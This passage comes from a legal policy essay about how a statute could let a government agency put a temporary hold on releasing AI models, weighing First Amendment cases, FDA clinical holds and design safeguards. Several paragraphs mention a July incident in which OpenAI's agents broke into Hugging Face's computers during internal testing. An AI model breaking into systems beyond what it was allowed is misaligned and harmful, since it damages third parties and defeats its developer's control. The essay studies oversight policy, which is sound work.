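In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded that the chatbot's output was speech. The judge wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", and let the case continue. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Justice Barrett has also suggested that First Amendment protection may depend on whether a person made the expressive choice.

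Barthold has the better argument about ordinary answers. People read a model's explanation of a tax law much as they would read a book, and a government that could freely control these answers would have great power over what people learn. But protecting the answers does not make every hold unlawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. Under this approach, the government needs an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

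The Supreme Court used a similar test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that would shut the app down in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court gave weight to the government's predictions about national security. Barthold thinks the decision was a mistake, but it is probably the government's most useful precedent for a hold.

The facts of the July break-in would also help the government. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, which is conduct even though they did it by generating text. A hold to find out whether the next model would do the same has little to do with ideas. A hold to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon would depend more directly on the content of its answers, so it would face stricter review. The government could still win such a case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban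 on giving even peaceful advice to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But Lin quoted the same decision to support the principle that national security does not excuse judges from protecting constitutional rights.

Because courts could rule either way, Congress would be safer including the *Freedman* protections from the start. These protections would add work for Commerce but would not prevent a short hold.

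### How far the drug comparison works

AI developers, unlike drug companies, need no permission to start testing or to release a product. The hypothetical statute would change this only for releases, so it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during internal testing. The clinical hold is a closer match for that case than a hold on release, because the FDA uses it to stop dangerous experiments already under way. A statute meant to prevent a similar break-in would have to cover internal testing, as the FRONTIER Act would.

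The case for acting before release is stronger for published weights than for drugs, because a manufacturer can recall unsold pills but a developer cannot recall published weights. The case is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's computers, since the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A statute could therefore require a waiting period before a developer publishes weights, and rely more on quick withdrawal for online services. Withdrawal would not undo an attack that had already happened, so the most dangerous online models might still need a waiting period.

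Advance notice of a hold could prompt a developer to release a model early, a problem the FDA does not have. A filing requirement would solve this once in force, because releasing the model before the 30 days were up would be illegal. But developers would know about the bill while Congress debated it, and some might release models before it took effect, much as people may have rushed to get truck licenses before the training deadline.

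A hold also keeps a model from people who would use it well. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". A clinical hold can likewise delay a drug that might help sick people, and the FDA sometimes lets particular patients have the drug anyway. Commerce did something similar on June 26, when it restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Officials who choose the organizations could favor some companies, so the statute should state who qualifies.

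Finally, a 30-day delay matters much more in AI than in medicine, where developing a drug takes years. GPT-5.6 became widely available in July, and by late September OpenAI was canceling the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A month is a large part of the time that a model remains its developer's best product. The public may also gain less from a hold as the weeks pass, since OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. The same pace gives an agency little time to examine one model before the next arrives, which is a reason to start testing well before the planned release.

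### Design features that the precedents support

The table lists features that would make a hold easier to defend in court. Some of the precedents are binding interpretations of the Constitution, while others only show that a similar procedure has worked.

| Feature | Precedent |
|---|---|
| A statute that expressly covers AI releases | *West Virginia v. EPA* and *NFIB v. OSHA*, where agencies relied on laws that did not clearly cover what they did |
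| A filing 30 days before release, with permission to proceed if the agency is silent | The FDA's rule for new drug trials |
| Published grounds for a hold | The FDA's clinical hold regulation; *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* |
| Evidence about the particular model and the harm it could do | *Sorenson* and the truck drivers' case, where agencies' figures did not support their fears |
| Reasons in the order itself | *Mack Trucks*, where the court ignored an argument that appeared only in a brief |
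| A chance to respond first if time allows, and otherwise a hearing within days | *Barry v. Barchi*; *Hodel*; Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic |
| A fixed end date, with no renewal on the same facts | *SEC v. Sloan* |
| The burden of proof on the government, and a quick court decision | *Freedman v. Maryland* |
| Partial holds that allow testing, repairs and defensive work | The FDA's partial holds; the Boeing 737 MAX order, which allowed flights without passengers |
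| Technical assessors who are not negotiating with the developer | Judge Lin's ruling, where the official who assessed Anthropic was also bargaining with it |

The end date is the hardest feature to get right. *Sloan* favors a short hold that officials cannot renew at will, but the Boeing grounding had to last much longer. Congress could address both situations by letting the agency act alone for 30 days and requiring it to convince a judge after that. In the July example, Commerce would have a month to find out whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. To extend the hold, Commerce would need evidence from the model itself, because the break-in by an older research model would no longer be enough.
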